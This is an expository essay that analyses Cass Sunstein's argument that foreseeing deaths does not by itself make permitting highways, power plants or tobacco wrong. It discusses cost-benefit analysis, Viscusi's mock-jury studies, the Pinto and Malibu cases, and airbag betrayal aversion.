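# Sunstein's argument that foreseeable deaths do not by themselves make a permitted activity wrong

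## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Governments permit many activities knowing that people will die as a result. They build highways, license power stations and allow the sale of tobacco and alcohol. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues that this knowledge does not by itself make the activity, or the decision to permit it, morally wrong. Lawyers, philosophers and psychologists who write about risk have challenged his argument on several grounds.

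Suppose that a highway agency is about to approve thirty miles of new road between two towns. Similar roads have one death for every hundred million miles driven, and the agency's engineers forecast two hundred million miles of driving a year. They should therefore expect about two deaths a year, or sixty over thirty years. If the deaths are independent of each other, roughly one year in seven will pass without any, but the chance of thirty years without a death is negligible. So the officials know, in any ordinary sense of the word, that people will die on the road. They approve it anyway because it will save thousands of people time every day and bring trade to both towns.

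Is it wrong to approve an activity knowing that it will cause deaths? Such deaths are foreseeable, meaning that the agent knows or should expect that they will result from the activity, whether or not anyone knows who will die. In private life, this knowledge usually makes the act wrong. A man who burned his rubbish every autumn, knowing that the smoke would kill two of his neighbours, would be doing something terrible, and the convenience of the fires would not excuse him. Yet few people judge highway engineers this way, even though engineers can foresee that people will die on the roads they design.

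The question is whether foreseeable deaths by themselves make it wrong for the agency to approve the road. Whether the agency should have paid for better crash barriers is a separate question, and Sunstein (2005), in *Moral Heuristics*, accepts that it would make sense to do more to reduce risks of this kind. Other faults in the decision, such as a bribe or a route that spares the rich district and cuts through the poor one, are also set aside. It helps to assume that the road adds to the total number of deaths. If it drew traffic away from an older and more dangerous road, fewer people might die overall, and approving it would be much easier to defend.

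### Sunstein and the texts

Sunstein has spent much of his career, both as a scholar and as an official, defending the use of cost-benefit analysis in regulation. His Harvard Law School faculty profile, *Cass R. Sunstein*, lists among his books *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018) and, with the economist Richard Thaler, *Nudge* (2008). He taught at the University of Chicago until 2008, when he moved to Harvard. According to the curriculum vitae hosted by Harvard Law School, he served from September 2009 to August 2012 as Administrator of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations proposed by federal agencies. He made the argument about foreseeable deaths as a professor, several years before he took that office and had regulatory decisions of his own to defend.

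Sunstein's argument appeared in 2004 in *Moral Heuristics and Moral Framing*, an article in the *Minnesota Law Review*. A year later he presented it to a different audience in *Moral Heuristics*, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints long articles with short commentaries and a reply from the author. The commentators included philosophers, psychologists and lawyers. In his reply, *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics* (2005), Sunstein answered about two dozen commentaries and held to his main claim that moral rules of thumb are common and lead people into moral errors. *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong* (2005) defended the same claim against the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who thinks that simple rules of thumb mostly serve people well. In a later article for the *Vermont Law Review*, Sunstein drew again on the Minnesota article, and on a chapter he had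 written with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

Foreseeable deaths are a small part of these writings, whose main subject is the moral heuristic, Sunstein's term for a simple moral rule of thumb that usually works well but gives wrong answers in some cases. He looked for such rules in attitudes to punishment, human cloning, pollution permits and euthanasia, among other things. In the 2005 article, he discusses foreseeable deaths for a few paragraphs while explaining why people condemn companies that weigh money against lives. His reasoning there is compressed, and he states some of its most important conditions in half a sentence or less.

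### Intending, foreseeing, doing and permitting

A dentist and a torturer who drill a tooth both know that it will hurt, but only the torturer intends the pain. Harm is intended if it is the agent's aim or chosen means, and merely foreseen if it is an expected side effect. A rough test is whether the agent's plan would still work if, by luck, the harm did not occur. The dentist could carry on, but the torturer, who needs the pain to get a confession, would have to try something else. By this test, the highway agency merely foresees the deaths on its road, because thirty years without a fatal crash would not frustrate any of its aims. An agent can be certain that a harm will occur and still merely foresee it, as the dentist may be about the patient's pain.

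How the agent is connected to the harm is a separate matter. Someone who pushes a man into a lake to drown does harm. A bystander who could throw him a rope, and does not, allows harm. Suppose the town council licenses a company to run speedboats on the lake, knowing that every few summers a boat will hit a swimmer. The council has permitted others to do something harmful. It has done more than stand by, because the boats run with its approval and it could have refused, but it has not driven a boat into anybody. Permission differs from doing and allowing harm because the harm reaches the victim through somebody else's decision.

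A government can permit an activity by approving it or by not banning it. The speedboat company needs the council's approval before it can operate. A tobacconist may need no approval if the law leaves cigarettes on sale, and legislators who have never voted on a ban may feel that they have done nothing. But both the council and the legislators could stop the activity, and both know roughly what will follow if they do not.

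Doing harm is different from intending it, though the two distinctions are easy to confuse. A nephew who watches his rich uncle drown and withholds a rope because he wants the inheritance intends a death that he only allows. A boatman who reverses over a swimmer he has not seen does harm without intending or foreseeing it.

### Who dies, and when the judgment is made

When the agency approves the road, nobody can name the people who will die on it. They are statistical victims, known only as an expected number of deaths. Identified victims are known individuals, such as a miner trapped underground. Governments and the public will often spend far more to rescue the miner than they would have spent on a safety measure that prevents one expected death.

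An expected number of deaths and a small risk to each person can describe the same fact. If forty thousand people regularly use a road, and each has a one in twenty thousand chance of dying on it in a given year, the expected number of deaths that year is two. A driver thinking about the commute will probably have the small risk in mind, while an official reading the annual forecast sees two expected deaths.

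A risky act can be judged ex ante, by its prospects before the outcome is known, or ex post, by what actually happened. Suppose a woman dies at a bend where a barrier costing $200,000 would have saved her. Ex post, the agency let her die to save $200,000, and her family will find that unforgivable. Ex ante, the agency had three hundred similar bends and could not tell where the crash would happen, so protecting her would have meant protecting all three hundred, at a cost of $60 million. Both descriptions are true, but they give very different impressions of the same decision, and a jury hearing the family's case starts from the ex post one.

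In this example, the two distinctions coincided because a statistical victim became an identified one when the crash happened. But victims can remain statistical even after they die. Soot from a power station may shorten many lives, but the people affected die of heart and lung diseases that also have other causes. Even afterwards, a doctor usually cannot say which of the dead would have lived without the power station, so no family appears before a jury on behalf of an identified victim.

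### Consequences, duties and the price of a risk

In *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*, Sunstein (2013) briefly defines the two broad families of moral theory behind the dispute. Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences, which one must measure, add up and rank. Deontologists hold that some actions are wrong even if they have good consequences. On a deontological view, for example, you should not throw a person in front of a speeding train even if fewer people would die as a result, and slavery is wrong regardless of any calculation of its benefits.

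A consequentialist would compare the world with the road and the world without it, counting the deaths along with the time saved, the trade and the faster ambulances. The officials' knowledge of the deaths would carry no separate weight. A deontologist could agree that the road does more good than harm and still ask whether approving it wrongs the people who will die. It may well not wrong them. Many deontologists think that the difference between intending and foreseeing harm, or between doing and allowing it, explains why some deaths wrong the victim and others do not. A deontologist therefore need not condemn the highway agency.

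In his 2005 article, Sunstein avoids choosing between these families. His benchmark is what he calls weak consequentialism, the view that the social consequences of law count, other things being equal, in deciding what law should do. Someone who believes firmly in individual rights can accept that much. In the 2013 draft, he goes further and asks whether deontology as a whole might be a rule of thumb for producing good consequences, but he concludes that psychological research cannot settle the question.

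Cost-benefit analysis means comparing the gains and losses of a decision in a common unit, usually money, before deciding. Imagine that the agency could put a barrier down the middle of the new road for $30 million, and that over its lifetime the barrier would prevent two expected deaths. To compare the two, the agency needs a sum of money for each death prevented. Economists supply one called the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. They might look at what buyers spend on safer cars, or at the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. The calculation is a division:

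value of a statistical life = amount paid ÷ reduction in the risk of death

If people will typically pay $100 each to remove a risk of one in 100,000, then 100,000 of them would together pay $10 million for a measure expected to save one of them, so the value is $10 million. (In *Moral Heuristics*, Sunstein imagines a car company that will spend no more than this for each life saved, and he notes that the figure is well above the one used by the United States Environmental Protection Agency.) At $10 million a death, the barrier has benefits of $20 million and costs $30 million, so it fails the test, at least if preventing deaths is all it does. If it prevented four expected deaths, it would pass.

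The name of the measure misleads many people. The measure summarises what people do when the risks are small. It does not put a price on any particular person, and hardly anyone would agree to certain death for $10 million. Whether it is a proper guide to public decisions is disputed. Sunstein notes that consequentialists tend to favour cost-benefit analysis, while some of its strongest critics object on broadly deontological grounds. The division is not strict, however. A consequentialist might think that money is a poor measure of what matters, or care a great deal about whether the people who gain are also the people who bear the risk. A deontologist might be content to let the agency count costs when it chooses between barriers, as long as it violates nobody's rights.

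### The firm, the licensor and the builder

People who argue about foreseeable deaths often move without notice between three agents in quite different positions.

Suppose a power company burns coal, knowing that the smoke will kill some of the people who live downwind. The company does not want these deaths, but its own operations cause them, and it earns money from those operations.

The environmental agency permits the harm by letting the company burn coal, while the deaths come about through the company's decision to run the plant. But the agency has powers and duties that the company lacks. It can require filters, limit the plant's hours or refuse the permit, and it is supposed to act for the people downwind as well as for those who want cheap electricity.

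A highway agency is different again, because the government builds the hazard itself. Officials chose the route, the width of the lanes and the sharpness of the bends, so they cannot say that they only allowed somebody else to go ahead. But drivers also make choices, and many crashes follow from a driver's mistake, which leaves the agency in a somewhat better position than a government that owned and ran the coal plant.

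Sunstein's examples cover all three. He begins with a car manufacturer deciding whether to pay for safety features. He goes on to highways and coal-fired power plants, which he describes as things that government allows, and then to companies that make tobacco products and governments that do not ban them. Describing highways as something government allows is a little odd, since governments normally plan and pay for them.

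A reason that excuses one of these agents may not excuse another. A legislature might leave cigarettes on sale because a ban would create a black market, or because adults should be free to take risks with their own health. These are reasons against a ban, but they don't by themselves show that a tobacco company does nothing wrong in making and advertising cigarettes. Conversely, a company that honestly kept to an official safety limit may have a good defence, while the regulator that set the limit carelessly has none.

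## The argument step by step

The passage on foreseeable deaths in Sunstein's 2005 article begins with a car company that will spend no more than $10 million for each life saved. The company leaves out safety precautions that would cost $100 million and save four lives, or $25 million per life. Sunstein expects ordinary people to condemn the company and asks why they would.

His answer is that they are applying a rule: "Do not knowingly cause a human death." In everyday life it is a good rule. Someone who is playing a sport or working in the yard should stop if he believes that carrying on will kill people. Sunstein says that the rule does a great deal of good. What he rejects is the idea that it has no exceptions, and his reasoning comes down to four steps:

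1. If the rule has no exceptions, it is always wrong to do something knowing that people will die as a result.
2. Governments that allow new highways or coal-fired power plants know that people will die as a result. So do companies that make tobacco products or alcohol, and governments that do not ban them.
3. At least some of these decisions are not wrong.
4. The rule therefore has exceptions, and the fact that deaths are foreseeable is not enough to make a decision wrong.

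Anyone who accepts the first three steps has to accept the last. Sunstein does not need all of his examples, because a single activity that foreseeably causes deaths without being wrong is enough to establish his conclusion. A reader who thinks tobacco companies behave atrociously but building highways is fine already accepts that conclusion.

Nearly the whole argument depends on the claim that some of these decisions are not wrong, and Sunstein gives it little support beyond calling the opposite view "implausible." This may be fair enough, since few people who saw the casualty forecast for a new bypass would conclude that nobody should ever build one. He hinted at a further reason when he replied to a commentator who had suggested that people see pollution as a failure to cooperate, and would rather ban it than let companies trade in permits. Sunstein asked whether people really want to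 ban pollution, since they would also have to ban cars and major sources of electricity. An exceptionless rule against foreseeable deaths would require people to give up at least as much. Still, a person could want to ban coal, which has substitutes, and keep cars.

The rule forbids *causing* a death, but in Sunstein's examples the government only *allows* highways and power plants. If allowing is not causing, a permit for a power plant does not break the rule and so is not a counterexample to it. *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy*, a commentary on Sunstein's article in the *Tulsa Law Review*, describes the rule more broadly, as a reluctance to make decisions that one knows will lead to somebody's death, and this version clearly covers permits.

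The narrow version of the rule also has exceptions if it is ever acceptable to run a coal plant or build a highway. The power company puts the soot into the air itself, and a highway agency builds its own road. A defender of the narrow version could insist that officials who license a power plant cause no deaths, but that defense would apply only to the licensing officials.

Sunstein denies that we should disapprove of "any action taken when deaths are foreseeable". He therefore has to hold only that some such actions are acceptable, not that most are or that a particular power plant is. In *Moral Heuristics and Risk*, Sunstein (2010) similarly argues that problems arise when people treat a simple moral rule as universal.

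### Few, unintended and desirable

Sunstein says that knowingly causing deaths is not always unacceptable, at least when the deaths are "relatively few", they are an "unintended byproduct", and the activity that produces them is generally desirable. He does not say that people may knowingly cause deaths whenever it is useful. He states the claim and its conditions in half a sentence, and all of them are less clear than they look.

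Sunstein does not say what the deaths are "relatively few" compared with. Two deaths a year on a thirty-mile road may seem few beside the thousands of people who use it every day, but the total for all U.S. roads is harder to call few. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) report *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts that year's traffic deaths at about 36,640, down from 39,254 in 2024. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) estimates a further 7,770 for the first three months of 2026.

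Yet the risk in any one journey is tiny. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates*, a separate series, give a rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the first half of 2026. At that rate, if 180 people each drove 10,000 miles a year for fifty years, the expected number of deaths would be about one.

It therefore matters whether Sunstein means the deaths from one decision or from the whole practice. If he means one decision, almost any road will pass, and an agency could make a dangerous highway acceptable by approving it in ten short sections. If he means the whole practice, road building might fail, because roads kill tens of thousands of people a year. Perhaps the most sensible reading is that the deaths must be few in relation to what the activity achieves. But then the condition sets no limit of its own, and whether an activity passes depends on how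 the agency weighs the deaths against the benefits.

Nobody can count deaths from coal pollution the way they count road deaths. Police record who died in a crash, but researchers have to estimate the deaths from soot by comparing death rates among people who breathe more of it and people who breathe less. Sunstein says only that some people will die from the pollution of a new coal plant.

The second condition, that the deaths are an unintended by-product, is easier to apply. All of Sunstein's examples meet it. Even the tobacco company would prefer its customers to live long lives and keep smoking. He does not explain why the lack of intention should make the deaths easier to accept, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

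Whether an activity is generally desirable depends a good deal on how one describes it. Generating electricity is clearly desirable, but generating it from coal may not be if gas or wind could supply the same power with fewer deaths at a slightly higher price. Transport is clearly useful, but a bypass that saves each driver forty seconds might not be. An official who wants a project approved can always describe it more broadly. To prevent this, officials would have to ask what the particular plant or road adds over the alternatives, and Sunstein's phrase does not require them to.

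### Tobacco and alcohol

Tobacco fits these conditions badly, though Sunstein mentions it in the next sentence as though it illustrated them. He says hundreds of thousands of people will die from it. He does not name a country or a period, but if he means the United States in one year, the number is at least five times the road deaths of 2025, which is hard to describe as relatively few. Smoking is also not obviously desirable, since many smokers wish they had never started.

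The words "at least" may explain this. Sunstein says that causing death knowingly is not always unacceptable, *at least* if the conditions hold. On a strict reading, he is identifying the cases in which he feels most confident, and an activity that doesn't meet the conditions might still be acceptable for some other reason. Tobacco would then be a harder case, and he would need to give that other reason.

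A justification is easier to find for the government than for the company. Worries about a black market or about adults' freedom may justify the government in leaving cigarettes on sale, but the manufacturer can't use that defence.

The cigarette example may backfire with readers who already believe that tobacco companies act wrongly. The rule against knowingly causing death implies that the companies do act wrongly, which will seem right to these readers and may make them trust the rule more. The highway example is enough to support Sunstein's argument, and he would have done better to leave cigarettes out.

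Alcohol, which he mentions in half a dozen words, is a better example in one respect. Most people who drink enjoy it and come to little harm, so drinking has a stronger claim to being generally desirable. But drinkers also kill people who had no part in the decision to drink, such as pedestrians hit by drunk drivers. These deaths are also counted as road deaths, so a government that permits both alcohol and driving would struggle to attribute them to one permission or the other.

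### What Sunstein does not claim

The argument does not commit anyone to the present level of safety. Sunstein concedes that it would make sense to do more to reduce the risks. This concession is brief but important, because officials approve a specific design, with certain bends and barriers. If they leave out a $3 million barrier that would prevent four deaths, they may well be wrong to approve that design. A road with the barrier could still be acceptable, although some people will die on it too. The deaths that remain after every sensible precaution are the test of the rule, since nobody can blame them on carelessness.

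He also thinks that some pollution is plainly wrong. A few paragraphs later, when discussing tradable pollution permits, he says that this includes pollution that amounts to intentional or reckless harm. Lawyers usually call people reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk. So a company that knows its smoke is killing people might be reckless in this sense, depending on whether it has a justification.

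In a footnote to the passage, Sunstein sets aside cases in which those who benefit are rich and those who bear the costs are poor. He accepts that fairness may sometimes justify departing from cost-benefit analysis in such cases. His defence therefore excludes many real power plants, or at least leaves them undecided, because wealthy people tend not to live near them.

Sunstein also does not want people to give up the rule. He thinks simple moral rules may well lead to better results than any workable alternative, partly because people who reason case by case tend to favour themselves. For example, an executive who judges case by case whether foreseeable deaths are justified will probably decide that they are.

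### Two companies

Sunstein supports his diagnosis by comparing two imaginary companies. Company A sells its product to ten million customers even though it knows the product will kill ten people. Company B also has ten million customers, and it knows that its product creates a one in a million risk of death. Either company could have removed the danger for $100 million. Sunstein predicts that people would punish A more severely, though he had collected no data, but he says there is no difference between the two.

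In one respect he is clearly right. Company B's expected number of deaths is the number of customers multiplied by the risk to each:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

Both companies therefore expect ten deaths, and both have declined to spend $10 million for each death prevented. If the customers' risks are independent of each other, B can also be practically certain that somebody will die. One customer escapes with a probability of 1 − 1/1,000,000, so the chance that all ten million escape is

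(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ e^−10 ≈ 0.000045

or about 0.005 per cent, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Company B has roughly one chance in 22,000 of killing nobody. Its managers may prefer to talk about a small risk, but if they know how many customers they have, they lack only a multiplication to know what A knows.

The two cases still differ slightly. Company A knows that there will be ten deaths, while Company B has only about a one in eight chance of exactly ten and a 92 per cent chance of five to fifteen. This difference hardly matters, because no real company could know the exact number in advance, and A's "ten" would have to be the same kind of forecast as B's.

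The assumption of independence matters much more, and Sunstein does not state it. Suppose that B's product is perfectly safe unless a fault occurs in the factory. The fault has a one in a thousand chance of occurring and would kill ten thousand customers. Each customer, not knowing whether the fault has occurred or whom it would kill, still faces a risk of one in a million, and the expected number of deaths is still ten. But there is now a 99.9 per cent chance that nobody will die, so Company B, unlike Company A, does not know that it will kill people.

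Scientific doubt can have the same effect. B's chemists might think it equally likely that an additive is harmless and that it kills two customers in every million. The expected number of deaths is again ten, the average of zero and twenty, but there is an even chance that the additive will kill no one. Early evidence about a pollutant often leaves this kind of doubt. In such cases B does not know that its product will kill anyone, so a rule against *knowingly* causing death can treat the two companies differently without any error of arithmetic. This does not show that B is less to blame, and some people would think it worse to gamble with ten thousand lives at once.

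So Sunstein's claim holds for risks that are independent and well understood, as those of ordinary driving more or less are. For such risks, it would be odd to condemn A and excuse B. But comparing the two companies doesn't establish which judgment to change. Sunstein would have people judge A as leniently as they judge B, while somebody horrified by A could accept every step of the calculation and decide that B is just as bad. It takes something like the highway example to suggest that both should be judged mildly.

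A variation on the example strengthens Sunstein's argument. Suppose a supermarket chain's delivery vans drive 300 million miles a year. At the National Safety Council's rate, the chain should expect three or four deaths annually, and it has only about a 3 per cent chance of a year without any. If the chain were split into 300 firms that each drove a million miles a year, each firm should expect one death in about ninety years, so no owner would know that anyone will die this year. The vans, the roads and the number of deaths would be the same. If foreseeing deaths were enough to make the deliveries wrong, splitting up the chain would make them innocent without saving anybody.

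One could reply that the large chain is more to blame because it can do more. It sets the delivery times for its whole fleet, and it can see a pattern of crashes that no small firm would notice. That seems right, but then the reason for blaming the chain is its control over the danger. Its knowledge matters because it gives the chain a chance to act.

### An exception and a presumption

A rule can have exceptions and still be demanding. Sunstein says that it is wrong to lie or steal, but that it is probably obligatory to do either if it would save a human life. Lying still requires an excuse in ordinary circumstances. Similarly, one could replace the exceptionless rule against knowingly causing death with a strong presumption that it is wrong to do so without a very good reason. The highway agency would still need such a reason, but it could point to the ambulances, the food deliveries and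 the thousands of people who get to work.

This presumption is different from cost-benefit analysis, though the two will often agree. Take a project with benefits of $21 million, two expected deaths and no other costs. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the project has a net benefit of $1 million. A cost-benefit analyst, who treats the deaths only as costs, would approve it. Someone who holds the presumption would probably refuse, because knowingly causing two deaths requires a much better reason than a surplus of $1 million.

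Sunstein's four steps are compatible with both views. Even someone who thinks that foreseeable deaths nearly always make an activity wrong can accept his conclusion by making an exception for highways. The steps are enough to refute the exceptionless rule, but Sunstein also wants to defend the car company. That a society may build roads does not show that a manufacturer may leave out a precaution that would cost $25 million per life saved. He also has to show that saving money can be a good enough reason to accept deaths, and say how much money is enough, and the highway example cannot establish either point.

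### Trusting one judgment and doubting another

Sunstein treats two similar intuitions differently. He relies on most people's feeling that highways are acceptable, but explains away their feeling that the calculating car company is not. Both are quick, confident moral judgments. If one may come from a rule of thumb applied outside its proper range, the other may too.

People grow up with roads, use them every day, and rarely meet the families of those who died on them, so they have every reason to find road deaths acceptable. A visitor from a country without cars who learned that cars kill more than 36,000 people a year in America might think that habit had dulled Americans' judgment. On this view, comparing highways with the car company should make people more worried about highways.

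Sunstein has a partial answer, because he thinks moral intuitions are most reliable in familiar settings and least reliable in exotic ones, and roads are very familiar. But a company's decision against a safety feature is not exotic either, since juries hear about such decisions and most people have owned a product that could have been a little safer.

A better answer is that the acceptance of highways rests on reasons as well as feeling, and a person would still accept those reasons after thinking hard about the deaths. A country that closed its roads would lose lives as well as money, because patients would not reach hospitals and fire engines would not reach fires. Those reasons support having roads in general, but they give much less support to the last few miles of a lightly used bypass or to a high speed limit.

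One could also keep both judgments. The highway agency acts for the people who use its roads and makes no profit from the deaths, while the car company keeps the money it saves. If people object to that profit, the highway is no counterexample, because the agency makes none. Sunstein would need an example involving a company. Cigarettes will not work, for the reasons given above, but selling cars might. A manufacturer knows that if it sells enough cars, some of its customers will die in them, however carefully it builds them. It profits from every sale, and hardly anyone thinks selling cars is wrong. So people accept that a company may profit from an activity in which it foresees deaths. They must be condemning something narrower in Sunstein's company, such as its decision to put a price on a particular precaution and refuse to pay it.

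## Why people condemn those who count the deaths

Sunstein thinks that people who condemn the car company for its calculation have answered an easier question in place of a harder one. He takes this idea from Kahneman and another psychologist, Shane Frederick, who describe a heuristic as a kind of substitution. For example, someone who does not know whether suicide or homicide kills more people may instead consider which comes to mind more easily. Because the news is full of murders, he may well wrongly answer homicide.

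To judge whether the car company struck a defensible balance between safety and the other things its customers want, one would have to know how many cars it sells, what the precaution costs and how much people will pay to avoid a small risk. Whether the company knew that people would die is a much easier question. Sunstein suggests that people answer the easier question and treat the answer as if it settled the harder one. He calls this a "cold-heart heuristic", a rule that anyone who knows he will cause a death and goes ahead must be a monster.

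People react this way to a formal analysis because it puts the deaths in writing. Sunstein's company had to write down the four deaths to work out that its precaution cost $25 million per life. A competitor that sold an equally dangerous car without doing the calculation would have no such document. *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy* points out that people who use cost-benefit analysis can seem callous even if they are trying to minimize total deaths.

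Sunstein also thinks the judgment is quick and intuitive, and that slower reasoning could correct it but often doesn't. This is a separate claim, because people might respond to a company's knowledge of the deaths after thinking carefully about why that knowledge matters.

### The mock jurors

Sunstein's main evidence is an experiment in the economist W. Kip Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000). Viscusi asked 489 people eligible for jury service to judge a car company, and each read one version of the case. In most versions, a safer electrical system would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million per life. The company had not installed it. The courts had already awarded a victim's family $800,000 in compensation, and the company had changed the design of its later cars. Participants read standard jury instructions, then decided whether to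 add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and how large they should be.

Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, reported a sequel, for which he recruited another 206 people. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, gives the main results of both:

| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no analysis | 85% | $1 million |
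| Made an analysis valuing each life at $800,000 | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Made an analysis valuing each life at $3 million, as NHTSA then did | no lower | $10 million |
| Ignored an analysis by a staff engineer (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Made an analysis and explained why such analyses are useful (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

Most participants wanted to punish the company whether or not it had analysed risks and costs, but they set smaller punitive awards when it had not. In an abstract of the original study, Viscusi writes that such analysis also makes awards more frequent, but the figures in his later summary show a clear effect only on their size.

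Sunstein's diagnosis does not explain why the award rose from $3.5 million to $10 million when the company put a higher value on life. Both companies expected ten deaths, and the one that used the higher value had, if anything, shown more concern. Viscusi suggests that jurors anchored on the company's figure. Jurors who want the penalty to exceed the value the company put on a life will name a larger sum if that value is $3 million than if it is $800,000. Anchoring, rather than outrage, may also explain some of the difference between awards against companies that did an analysis and those that did not.

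The comparison is also weak because the company that made no analysis saw some possible risk but did not believe it was significant, and it pointed out that the car had one of the best safety records in its class. Participants were therefore comparing a company that had underestimated a danger with companies that had measured it, whereas Sunstein's Companies A and B could both foresee ten deaths. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published direct test of his prediction about them and no independent replication of Viscusi's experiment.

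The company in Viscusi's study also refused a much cheaper precaution than the one in Sunstein's example, at $4 million per life saved instead of $25 million. The precaution narrowly failed a cost-benefit test at the $3 million per life that NHTSA then used. By 2015 the Department of Transportation was using $9.1 million, which would make preventing ten deaths worth $91 million, more than twice the precaution's cost. By that figure, the participants who thought the company should have paid for the safer system were right.

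But participants do not seem to have reached their judgments by thinking about the cost. In another version of the scenario in which the company had done no analysis, Viscusi lowered the price of safety to $1 million per life, which made the company's refusal much harder to defend. The share favouring punitive damages rose only from 85 to 92 per cent, and the median award stayed at $1 million. This is some of the best evidence for Sunstein's view that people were answering an easier question.

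In the last version in the table, participants read that similar analyses had led the company to strengthen its doors and add stability controls, and that it had chosen other design changes that might save more lives for less money. This information brought the median award back down to $1 million. People evidently can take such reasons into account, although three quarters of these participants still wanted to punish the company.

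Professional experience may help too. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jury-eligible people and were less inclined to insist on eliminating it.

### The Pinto and the Malibu

The psychologist Robert MacCoun was not surprised by Viscusi's result. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, he recalled the uproar over the Pinto, a small car that Ford sold in the 1970s. He repeated the usual version of the story, in which Ford rejected an $11 safety improvement to each Pinto because the improvement failed a cost-benefit analysis.

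Drawing on a 1991 article by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, Viscusi reports that Ford's analysis was about fires after rollovers, whereas the famous lawsuit was about a car that burned after being hit from behind. That 1972 crash killed the driver and seriously injured her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw. Ford did the analysis because it expected NHTSA to propose a safety regulation, and it estimated costs of $137.5 million and benefits of $49.6 million. At $11 a vehicle, the costs cover 12.5 million vehicles, so Ford was not deciding only about the Pinto.

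The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the courts later reduced to $3.5 million. The jury could have wanted to punish Ford even if it did not care that the company had counted deaths, because the plaintiffs also argued that Ford had put the fuel tank in a dangerous place and designed the filler pipe badly.

Ford's analysis was also poor. It valued each death by burning at $200,000, based on what courts usually awarded to a victim's estate. Such awards mainly replace lost income for the survivors and leave out most of what the victim would have given to stay alive. One can therefore object to Ford's analysis without objecting to cost-benefit analysis in general.

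In 1973, General Motors engineer Edward Ivey valued each death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. Years later, a drunk driver hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and six people suffered severe burns. The victims' lawyers said moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

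That remark sounds very much like the cold-heart heuristic. So does the comment "they knew", which jurors in another General Motors case kept repeating to an interviewer. But when Viscusi redid the Malibu calculation at $7 million per life, he found that moving the tank would have brought benefits of about $77 a car, roughly nine times the cost. An economist who used that figure would have moved the tank, so the jurors were right about the car, though they may have disliked the counting.

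Viscusi describes several other cases in which a company analysed a risk and then lost heavily in court. It is hard to know how much difference the analysis made without similar cases in which the company had not analysed the risk.

### After someone has died

Sunstein's second explanation, which he regards as compatible with the first, is that people judge the company after the fact. If a $50 part would have saved someone's life, they will be outraged and overlook all the other cars that would have needed the part.

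Suppose that the company in his earlier example sells two million cars. Fitting a $50 part to each would cost $100 million, and if the part saved four lives the price would again be $25 million per life. Before anyone has crashed, each buyer would be paying $50 to remove a risk of one in 500,000. At the company's limit of $10 million per life, that protection is worth

$10,000,000 × 4/2,000,000 = $20

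So the part costs more than twice what it is worth. Sunstein says the money would have been "wasted" on the people who never needed the part. This is a bit strong, since every buyer would have been safer and none could know in advance who would crash. But if $10 million is the right value, $50 would still be too much to pay for the part.

Six-year-old Sergio Jimenez died when the rear door of his mother's Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. A better latch would have cost fifty cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi observes that jurors are likely to compare the fifty cents with the boy's death, without considering how unlikely such an accident was. In a case about an escalator, Judge Frank Easterbrook remarked that an injured passenger "presents himself as a person, not a probability." The people protected by the escalator's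 stop button were not in court.

A jury could blame Chrysler for not spending the fifty cents even if nobody there had ever analysed the latch. This may explain why 85 per cent of Viscusi's participants wanted to punish the company that made no analysis, since people had died in that version too. It does not explain why they imposed larger fines on the companies that had made one. The cold-heart heuristic, the anchor or something else must explain that.

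Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie have also argued that juries are bad at setting punitive damages because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an event was once it has happened. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, rejected their case for reform. Sunstein's point does not depend on that dispute, because a juror who estimated the risk of a crash perfectly could still forget about the other two million cars. Sunstein does not claim that the view from before the accident is always better.

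### Airbags and betrayal

Sunstein draws another example from experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff. In 2003 they asked participants to choose between two equally priced cars. Drivers of the first car had a 2 per cent chance of dying from the impact in a serious crash. Drivers of the second had a 1 per cent chance of dying this way, but also an additional 0.01 per cent chance of being killed by the airbag.

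More than two thirds of the participants chose the first car. Out of 10,000 drivers in serious crashes, one would expect 200 to die in the first car and 101 in the second. So these participants accepted 99 additional deaths to avoid one death caused by an airbag. When Koehler and Gershoff offered a control group a plain choice between a 2 per cent risk and a 1.01 per cent risk, people chose the lower one, which shows that the participants had not misunderstood the numbers. Experiments with vaccines and smoke alarms gave similar results.

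Sunstein thinks people were applying a rule against rewarding betrayals of trust. The rule makes sense for babysitters and security guards but not for airbags, which cannot be disloyal. The experiment shows that people can care enough about how a death comes about to accept a larger risk of dying. It does not directly explain the anger at the car company, since the participants were choosing a car and had nobody to condemn.

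In their commentary on Sunstein's article, Koehler and Gershoff denied that this was necessarily a mistake. An airbag that kills a driver can make the driver's family and friends distrust manufacturers and safety agencies, and leave people feeling more vulnerable. If these are real harms, a sensible person might accept some extra risk to avoid them. They added that it would be unreasonable to avoid betrayal however much risk that added.

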